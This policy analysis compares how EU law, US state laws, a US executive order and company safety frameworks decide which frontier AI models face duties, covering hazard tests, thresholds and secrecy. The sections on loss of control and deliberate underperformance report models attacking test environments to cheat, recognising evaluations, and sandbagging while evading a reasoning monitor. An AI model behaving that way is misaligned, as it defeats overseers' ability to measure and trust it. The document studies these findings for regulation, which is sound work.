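Trials like this come too late to decide whether a duty applies to a new model. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. Righetti therefore suggests running trials about twice a year to check how to interpret the results of cheaper tests. He suggests this only for releases that a company can partly reverse, for example by tightening a closed model's filters, so the proposal excludes open-weight models.

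### Cyberattack and loss of control

Cyber skill is easier to test because an attack either works or fails. The UK institute uses 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, the hardest meant for experts. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks on average, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

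Small differences between models' scores on cyber tests mean little. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one leading model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. That gain is more than three times the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, though that gap was measured on a different set of tasks. Results also depend on the type of test. The institute found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks but matched the older Opus 4.5 in simulated networks. If a legal threshold named only "cyber capability", the same model could meet it on one type of test and miss it on another.

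The institute also commissioned a trial with people. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to complete three multi-stage attacks between September 2025 and January 2026, and gave half of the participants access to AI. AI's effects on whether participants completed a whole attack were mostly not statistically significant, and almost no one finished the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technically trained participants.

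Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, so this trial measured the models together with their safeguards, whereas the laboratory trial ran without filters. By the time the results came out in May 2026, Anthropic had previewed Mythos, which was far stronger than the models in the trial. A trial of human attackers also cannot measure what a model can do alone, which is the concern of SB 53's cyber route and OpenAI's Critical level.

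Tests for loss of control are the least settled. The UK institute breaks self-replication into simplified tasks, such as buying computing power or passing an identity check. On 11 of these tasks, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in the summer of 2025. A model that succeeds at the separate tasks may still be unable to perform them in sequence undetected.

Whether a model would use such abilities is a separate question. OpenAI gave its models nearly impossible hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The company acknowledges that a model may recognise when it is being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

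### Acting without proof

Companies have sometimes acted without waiting for better tests. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability level those protections were meant for. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials contributed to the decision. In those trials, models gave novices notable help with plans to acquire biological weapons.

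OpenAI gave its first High ratings in biology that summer, to ChatGPT agent and then to GPT-5. OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat" GPT-5 as High, without claiming that the model had reached that level. Astra's High rating in biology is also a precaution, and OpenAI says laboratory trials may change it.

The laboratory trial is a partial check on these decisions. Participants could use Opus 4 series models from the start and GPT-5 from 7 August, and the main result showed no significant benefit. The precautions may therefore have been early, but the trial was too small to show that they were unnecessary. Its results also came out in February 2026, long after both releases.

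The most consequential case is Astra's cyber rating. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level. It imposed the pauses and extra monitoring before finishing its assessment. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

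Over the next weeks, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

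OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system, both in protected configurations. They supervised for safety but gave no technical advice. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra gained privileges it should not have had in less than 12 hours.

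*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. One route to that level requires working attacks on many hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's own experts had described success against two. This may or may not conflict with Irregular's result, because the system card does not define "hardened". The rating had much better support than the August warning, but it was still a judgement that leaned towards caution.

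OpenAI released the model two days later. The "cannot rule out" finding had led to about four weeks of restrictions and delay, new safeguards, and limited access to the advanced cyber functions, but not a ban.

### "Cannot rule out" as a burden of proof

Critics of hazard-specific triggers can argue from this record that if no test can clear a strong model, every strong model crosses the threshold by default. The named danger would then no longer separate one leading model from another. General capability would decide which models carry the duty, as it does in the EU, but with more expensive testing.

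OpenAI's main tests for its High level in biology are nearing saturation, and it now gives a leading model that rating unless a laboratory trial shows otherwise. At higher levels, however, OpenAI still uses tests to judge that a model is below the threshold. It used four to assess whether Astra could help design a new pathogen, and the model stayed below the threshold in all of them.

In one of these tests, a model predicts how well altered versions of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble. Astra's predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the real results, below the threshold of 0.600. In another, the model predicts how well parts of newly found bat coronaviruses will enter the cells of various mammals. The best version of Astra scored 0.45, below the threshold of 0.75.

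The results are clear, but the thresholds used to interpret them are uncertain. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. None of the tests involves designing a dangerous pathogen, so someone must judge how closely the harmless tasks resemble the harmful one. Flaws in a test can also go unnoticed for a while. OpenAI retired an older test partly because some versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test software that each question had a single right answer.

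The argument for a "cannot rule out" standard is that it gives companies a reason to test their models well. If a law requires safeguards only once a company knows that its model can help make a weapon, a company that tests badly learns little and has no duty to add safeguards. If the law instead requires safeguards until the company shows that the model lacks this ability, poor testing leaves the duty in place. Anthropic adopted the second rule for itself in October 2024.

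The drawback is false alarms. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. People who defend networks are likely to be affected most, because their requests look like an attacker's. False alarms are tolerable when they trigger filters and monitoring, which a company can relax when better evidence arrives. They would do much more harm if they triggered a rule that forbade release altogether.

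A "cannot rule out" standard therefore works for escalation thresholds, provided that the company tests seriously. It is less useful for deciding which models a law covers. A law that covered every model whose dangerous capabilities could not be ruled out would cover nearly all leading models, as the EU's does. Its main advantage over the EU's law would be that it could also cover a less capable model with one worrying skill.

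A binding rule would also need companies to state how uncertain they are, which they have not done. OpenAI did not say whether it thought in August that Astra had a 5% or a 60% chance of being Critical. A company could honestly say at either probability that it cannot rule out the capability, but a court reviewing a regulator's order would want to know which probability applied. One solution would be to name the tests in advance and presume that a model has the capability unless it scores below a set mark on each. That would restore certainty, but the marks would need frequent revision, and companies would know exactly which tests to train against.

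### Deliberate underperformance

All of this assumes that a model does not underperform on purpose ("sandbag"). The UK institute has confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to. As of its report on models released up to October 2025, it had not detected any that did so without being told to.

OpenAI tested how well it could detect Astra deliberately underperforming, or "sandbagging". When instructed to underperform on the multiple-choice questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, Astra lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system read Astra's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor flagged fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged in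 secret.

A high score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. A model that breaks into a browser has the skill to do so, but one that fails may lack the skill, may have had poor tools or may be deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). A trigger based only on high scores would miss the danger in the last two cases. If a rule requires safeguards whenever a developer "cannot rule out" a capability, doubts about sandbagging count in favour of safeguards. But as those doubts grow, even honest developers will find it harder to show that a harmless model lacks the capability.

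### Results that do not line up

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds biological evaluations difficult to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, even though the providers work under the same law. This is a further problem for a regulator who wants to treat two companies alike.

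A model's score can depend heavily on how evaluators count refusals. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong, and refuses 20. Counting refusals as wrong gives 60%. OpenAI's adjustment gives 80%. SecureBio excludes refused questions, which gives 60 out of 80, or 75%. The same answers would therefore exceed a 70% threshold under OpenAI's and SecureBio's methods, but not if refusals counted as wrong.

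Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, cites OpenAI's treatment of refusals as a value judgement that looks like a technical method. The treatment favours overrating a model's danger over missing it. She considers this defensible and notes that OpenAI partly disclosed it, but argues that the AI Office cannot challenge such choices unless providers must identify them as choices.

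Uplift figures are no easier to compare. If 10% of people succeed without a model and 30% with one, a company could correctly report that success was three times as likely, that the odds of success were 3.9 times as high, or that the success rate rose by 20 percentage points. The 4.7 from the UK institute's protocol study is a ratio of odds, while the 1.4 from the laboratory trial is a ratio of success rates, so the two cannot be compared directly. The protocol study also assessed written plans, and the trial assessed laboratory work.

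Versions of the same model differ too. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the model with OpenAI's external biology filters off. Ordinary customers use it with the filters on, while approved specialists may get a version with fewer restrictions. GovAI found that evaluations mostly cover the standard public version and cover such trusted-access programmes less consistently. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that there is also no agreed way to judge how good the filters are.

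Common standards would fix part of this problem. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting biological uplift, and Aguirre and colleagues want standard uplift benchmarks for cyberattack. If every provider reported the raw score, the number of refusals, the tools it gave the model and which filters were on, a regulator could recalculate the results on the same basis. But a standard format would not make results from question sets and laboratory trials comparable, because the two measure different things.

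### Whether general benchmarks do better

A parity test has most of these faults too. General benchmarks also become saturated, and their questions leak into training data. Set-up affects scores just as much. On SWE-bench, which tests the repair of real software, the UK institute found that in late 2024 the best tools built by outsiders raised the success rate by almost 40% compared with the strongest model in a basic set-up. Models can also sandbag on subjects that aren't dangerous. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform secretly on ordinary programming tasks, the monitor that read its reasoning detected none of the sandbagging.

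General benchmarks are cheaper, less sensitive and easier to score. Models rarely refuse a mathematics problem, so evaluators seldom have to decide how to count refusals. Safety benchmarks, including those for the four risks specified in the EU's Code, are also still in development, according to a study by the Joint Research Centre.

A parity test also requires less evidence, because it only has to rank models, while a hazard test has to support a conclusion about something outside the test, such as whether a novice could make a pathogen. But the EU can rely on a ranking only because its legislators have already assumed that the most capable models pose systemic risks. If that assumption is wrong for a particular model, even an accurate ranking will not show the error, whereas the laboratory trial, despite its weaknesses, could at least produce results that the people running it did not expect.

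## Who names the dangers and who can move the line?

Tests can measure what a model does on a given task, but someone has to decide which dangers to test for and where to set each threshold. Under the rules described so far, a legislature, a security agency, a company or the European Commission may make these decisions.

California's legislature listed the dangers in a statute, so anyone can read the list and trace how legislators narrowed it during 2025. Changing the list takes another statute. Under Executive Order 14409, the Director of the NSA can change the cyber threshold without telling the public. A company can rewrite its policy whenever its leadership agrees, although SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes.

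EU legislators kept named dangers out of the scope test, and independent experts led the drafting of the Code, which specifies four. The Commission published the Code and can also amend the compute threshold. Adding a fifth danger to the Code would change what providers have to assess, but not which providers the AI Act covers.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, compares it with the previous version.

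| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment | No general commitment to pause |
| How far ahead the policy specifies safeguards | Two levels beyond current models | One level |
| Security against state-level thieves | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at full automation of an entry-level remote researcher's work | One threshold, at two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year |
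| Other dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with cyber operations under assessment | Known and new chemical and biological weapons, and sabotage by a model |

Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. It added regular Risk Reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a public list of safety goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

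Anthropic's main stated reason was a collective action problem. The old policy promised to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It also said that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved "overly rigid".

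Holden Karnofsky, who had described "if-then commitments" in 2024, led the rewrite. He argued that thresholds had proved more ambiguous than he and others expected. More than nine months after switching on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. A company may spend years unable to show that its model is safe or to convince anyone else that it is dangerous. Karnofsky expected that a company pausing alone at that point would look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

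Karnofsky also saw no plausible way to put the next set of safeguards in place in time without halting or nearly halting development, possibly for years. Readers generally took the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at capability levels that Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach within two years.

An unachievable requirement can distort the tests too. Anthropic would have had to stop if its staff had found that a model was over the line, so they were under pressure to find that it was not. Karnofsky said he had felt this pressure but did not think it had led to unreasonable decisions. The argument is serious because the evidence from biology tests is often unclear enough to support either finding.

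But Karnofsky's account also supports firm commitments. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak on weapons questions, since many teams had to cooperate to meet a public requirement. He thinks most of the pressure came from having an achievable public goal, which the new roadmap can provide without the threat of a pause. This one success can't show whether he is right, because the threat was in force at the time.

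### What the critics accept and reject

Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of the rewrite, and they still think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible warning, and a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable but justifies release anyway would not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would cite the change to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like the Risk Reports.

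They came to a more favourable view because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If it never would have, the old promise misled people, and it was better to withdraw it openly. They added that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it is.

The case for honesty is convincing where one company really cannot implement a safeguard alone, but it does not justify the whole rewrite. Williams and Freund point to commitments that Anthropic could easily have made whatever its competitors did, such as requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. The collective action argument also does not explain why Anthropic removed radiological, nuclear and cyber risks from the document, and the company gave no reason. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these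 risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy addresses.

### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's policy has always had some exception for what other developers do. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards, while making the case for government action, if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

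Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic begins with the safeguards it can manage alone and promises more in certain situations:

- If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does.
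- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" here means roughly that the model meets the threshold for automated research, so the first two promises do not apply to a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone with a known pathogen.

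If five competitors have highly capable models and only four can show that the risk is contained, the second promise does not apply. Although Anthropic adds safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a weapons threshold, under these clauses doubt about what competitors are doing also releases it from its promise to delay. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

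OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its own requirements for a danger if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is easy to meet if the other developer has no safeguards, so most of the protection depends on OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

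These clauses make thresholds that are supposed to depend on a particular danger also depend on a comparison with other developers. The companies compare how carefully their competitors behave, which is harder for outsiders to check than the model capabilities compared in the EU test. A law that applied to every developer would remove much of the reason for such clauses.

### The withheld US framework

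The government had still not published the framework under Executive Order 14409 in early November 2026, three months after completing it. The order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself, and policymakers had expected to see it. According to Axios, a White House official said the government would not "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified. Axios also reported that officials presented the final text at a meeting in August but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so participating companies rely largely on memory.

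Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the organisation acted because, in its view, the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts.

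The government soon released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, but on 30 October the government withheld all 60 pages it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government did so despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

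Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of the withheld pages. The framework, dated 31 July, takes up seven pages. A draft executive order, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority, takes up another seven. The remaining 46 pages are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before its release. The earliest message is dated 25 June, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the written rules.

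The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that partners' names come from confidential customer lists. There is also a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that detailed tests of cyberattack skill could help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own systems.

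These reasons justify withholding the benchmark and the partners' names better than they justify withholding everything. An attacker would learn little from knowing whether the review covers open-weight models or how a developer can dispute a finding. In September, 28 organisations, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but asked it to release the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that showing the rules only to the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. The government says it cannot separate any part for release. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on that claim.

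A Semafor columnist also criticised the secrecy but thought the government had little to hide yet, comparing the field to aviation in the 1920s. If that is right, publication would do less harm than the government fears.

Secrecy also lets officials change which models the framework covers without the public knowing. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that on 4 August officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models, which the framework exempts. That change would bring in a different group of developers, some of whom had not been at the meeting. The secrecy affects foreign governments too. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew whether any of them could become trusted partners, and the EU declined to comment.

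The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a bank or utility could judge whether it qualifies.

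The proposal would keep the benchmark secret while adding a check on its use. But the centres work under contract to the defence department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose errors they were meant to find, than of the developers.

### Dangers left off the lists

The lists of dangers differ more than their shared terms suggest. In the table below, "yes" for either company means that its current policy sets a threshold.

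| Danger | EU Code's specified risks | California and New York | Order 14409 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Studied only | No |
| Cyberattack | Yes | If the model acts without meaningful oversight | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | No | Studied only | As sabotage |
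| Large-scale manipulation | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Automated AI research | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Manipulation is the clearest omission. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked dangers, it said it would address the risk through rules on how people use its products and investigations of misuse. Slow changes in what people believe have no visible moment of disaster, so they fit badly with both OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy and California's requirement of a single catastrophic incident.

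Suppose a company trains a leading general model that proves unusually good at changing people's minds before an election. The EU test would cover the model even if no one had foreseen this skill, and the company would have to assess the risk. California's law would also cover the model, because of its training compute, but would not require the company to assess manipulation. The executive order would apply only if the model were also good at hacking.

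A general test would work less well for a small model tuned for persuasion and used in a companion app with millions of users. The model would fall below the frontier, so the EU's systemic-risk rules would cover it only if the Commission designated it, perhaps because of the number of users.

Anthropic's treatment of cyberattacks is better evidence for a general test, because it involves a real model. In February, the company removed the references to cyber operations from its policy, two months before it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Cyber operations had never been one of the policy's formal categories, so the edit may have changed little inside the company. Still, a developer with better information than any regulator had left out the danger that soon mattered most. A parity test would have covered Mythos Preview for its general capability alone.

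Neither the EU Code's four specified risks nor the state laws include automated AI research, although California's November proposals would let the state cap recursive self-improvement. A model that could replace a leading company's researchers would almost certainly be at the frontier, so the EU test would still cover it.

A general scope test keeps a leading model under the rules even if they don't name the danger it poses, but the provider can still fail to test for that danger. Companies that have signed the Code test for manipulation because the Code names it. They would have to find an unnamed danger through the Code's broader search for risks, and could miss it.

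### When the evidence changes fast

A list of dangers that its writer can easily change has advantages when models improve every few months. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself as a reason for stricter safeguards. By October 2024 the company had decided that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not require ASL-3 protections, and it made the threshold a checkpoint for further testing. In the same revision it added a threshold for AI research and extended one of the intervals between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing. If these details had been in a statute, Anthropic would have kept spending effort on a threshold it no longer believed in, and adding the one for AI research would have required an amendment.

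Companies have added dangers to their lists as well as removing them. For example, the Anthropic rewrite that removed nuclear weapons also added sabotage. But companies have a conflict of interest because they bear the burden of their own strict thresholds, and may find reasons to relax one just as a valuable model approaches it. The NSA has a different conflict of interest because it gathers intelligence through cyber operations and may want early access to the models it classifies.

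Procedural rules can limit these conflicts while still allowing the list of dangers to change. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the board must approve changes after consulting the company's oversight trust, and the company must publish the new text, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect. That record did not explain why the company had removed nuclear and cyber risks, but people outside the process could compare the two versions and ask, which they cannot do with the NSA's threshold.

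The case for flexibility is also stronger for thresholds than for the list of dangers. A virology test can become too easy within a year, so whoever runs it needs to be able to replace it quickly. The reasons for worrying about nuclear weapons or mass manipulation change much more slowly, so a body that wants to drop either danger from its list has time to publish its reasons and wait for objections first.

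## What the EU test could take from the other regimes

The EU's Code already lists specific dangers, but the list applies only to providers whose models are in the systemic-risk class. The wording of the AI Act determines whether the Commission could also use those dangers to decide which models belong in the class. The European Parliament's research service describes the Act as regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. That description fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, but the provisions on designation, expert alerts, rebuttal and updating allow more use of evidence about a particular danger.

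### Where the Act lets a danger count

Annex XIII, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account when it designates a model under Article 51(1)(b). Five measure size or reach: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the business users and the registered end-users. Point (d) covers the types of input and output, and gives "biological sequences" as an example. Point (e) covers "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model", including its autonomy and the tools it can access.

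Point (e) lets the Commission use a test of whether a model can break into a network, because such a test evaluates a capability. The Commission partly takes this approach in its published answers on the Act, where it writes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation. Both matter a great deal for cyberattack and loss of control.

Point (d) is of limited help because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The invented biology model, at 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, meets the compute criterion but not the output criterion, because it generates only genetic sequences.

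Article 51(1)(b) also requires a model's capabilities or impact to be "equivalent to those set out in point (a)", meaning equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The text supports reading "capabilities" as either overall ability or one particular ability. An otherwise mediocre model that attacks networks as well as the most advanced models do might qualify under the second reading, but not the first. "Impact" is a weaker basis for designating a model because it is dangerous, since recital 111, in the European Commission's copy, connects it with a model's reach in the EU market.

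The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a suspected danger from a model without comparing the model with any other. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, they may send an alert when they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". Suspicion that a model meets the conditions of Article 51 is a separate ground for an alert, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* also lists the two grounds separately.

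After an alert, the Commission informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and can then use its powers to assess the matter. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists requesting documents and obtaining access to models among those powers. An alert about a concrete risk can also lead to a designation, but the Commission must base that decision on Annex XIII, so evidence of a danger can start the procedure without being enough for a designation.

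Article 52(2), as quoted in the European Commission's *Article 52*, lets a provider contest classification by arguing that its model meets the condition but "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". Tests for named dangers are relevant to that argument because the Act defines systemic risk partly by foreseeable harm to health, safety and security. The provider can also argue that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, and general benchmarks are enough to support that argument.

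Safeguards generally do not count in deciding whether a model presents systemic risk. The European Commission reasons that a model with good mitigations still presents systemic risk, though the risk may be acceptable. Biden's order treated safeguards the same way. The extra duties also apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments, so a provider cannot delay them with a weak rebuttal.

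Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Delegated acts let the Commission change non-essential parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The article's examples of relevant developments are better algorithms and more efficient hardware, which are unrelated to danger. But under recital 111, benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, its capabilities and its "associated systemic risk". The Commission could therefore add a hazard benchmark to the general ones, but could not replace them with it, because the comparison with the most advanced models is part of the Act's definition, which the Commission cannot change under Article 51(3).

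### The review of the 10^25 line

So far, debate about updating the test has concerned the compute figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, recommends using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It advises against using compute to track a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach that level.

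They also valued compute because it rises with a developer's spending and outsiders such as cloud companies could check it without seeing trade secrets. But they warned that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. Models now improve by using more computing time to answer, by learning from other models' outputs, and by practising against themselves. They therefore recommended reviewing the threshold regularly.

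France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the threshold update out of its wider simplification of digital law.

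The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 left Articles 51, 52 and 90 and Annex XIII unchanged. It also kept the Commission's power to update the threshold and the annex. Parliament or the Council can object to an update within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. A new threshold notified to them on 1 February 2027 could normally take effect in May, or in August after an extension.

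An internal document had set the Commission's priorities in February. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, among other items, down its list. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that the review of the compute threshold was among the priorities, and that "de-prioritised" items might still be adopted in 2026. The Commission therefore gave the threshold review priority over the criteria that leave the most room for evidence about dangers.

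Updating the threshold was a priority, but the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July still sets it at 10^25. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

A higher compute threshold would cover fewer models, but it would not identify the dangerous ones any better. If the Commission chose 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California and New York, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would lose the presumption whether or not it could help someone make a weapon.

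### Four proposals

Guidelines are the easiest way to make the changes below, since the Commission can issue them alone, but they only explain how the Commission interprets the Act.

| Proposal | Borrowed from | Instrument | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard tests as part of the evidence for classification | Executive Order 14409 | Guidelines; a delegated act to write the tests into the criteria | Partly the Joint Research Centre's studies; the design below is inferred from the comparison |
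| A fixed danger level that keeps older models covered | OpenAI's 2021 baseline | New legislation; a delegated act for a limited version | Inferred from the comparison |
| Hazard evidence as the main ground for rebuttal | The executive orders and Anthropic's 2024 burden of proof | Guidelines | Bengio and others supported a rebuttal mechanism; basing it on hazards is inferred |
| A low-cost scope test, with dangers only for escalation | California, New York and developers' frameworks | A delegated act to move the line; new legislation to make it decisive | Erben and colleagues for scope, the Code for escalation; the combination is inferred |

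### Hazard tests as evidence for classification

The Joint Research Centre has already linked tests for danger to classification. Its collection with the study by Erben and colleagues also includes a study on safety benchmarks, and the editors list such benchmarks among the considerations for classifying models under Article 51(1) and Annex XIII.

Adding a hacking benchmark to the table that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed would do little to catch a narrow but dangerous model. Suppose the score gives equal weight to four general benchmarks and one hacking benchmark, all standardised. A model that is one unit behind the reference model on each general benchmark would have to be four units ahead on hacking to match the reference model's score, and few models, if any, would manage that.

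It would work better for the Commission to compare a model's hacking results separately with those of the leading models and treat a match as evidence for designation under Annex XIII(e). A low result would never take a model out of the class. The Commission could describe this practice in guidelines. It could also add hazard evaluations to point (e) by delegated act, since Article 52(4) lets it specify and update the criteria.

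The cost of testing depends on the danger. Automated hacking tests are fairly cheap, and the AI Office could run them on any open-weight model it can download. But Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial in biology cost $1.9 million. At that price, trials for ten candidate models would cost $19 million, and the results would come long after release. For biology, the Commission would have to rely on question sets and expert judgement, despite their weaknesses.

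Models would also have to be tested again when a provider improves them. The European Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shares a base with GLM-5.2 but scored far higher at building attacks, so a result for the older version would have greatly understated the newer one's ability.

Applying such a test through designation would largely answer an objection companies could raise, that it removes the certainty of a compute threshold. A developer can count operations in advance, but it cannot know how its model will compare at hacking with competitors' unreleased models. The European Commission does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or meet the safety duties unless it has designated their model. A smaller developer would therefore not have to guess whether the duties apply,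 though it could face new ones after release, when they are most disruptive.

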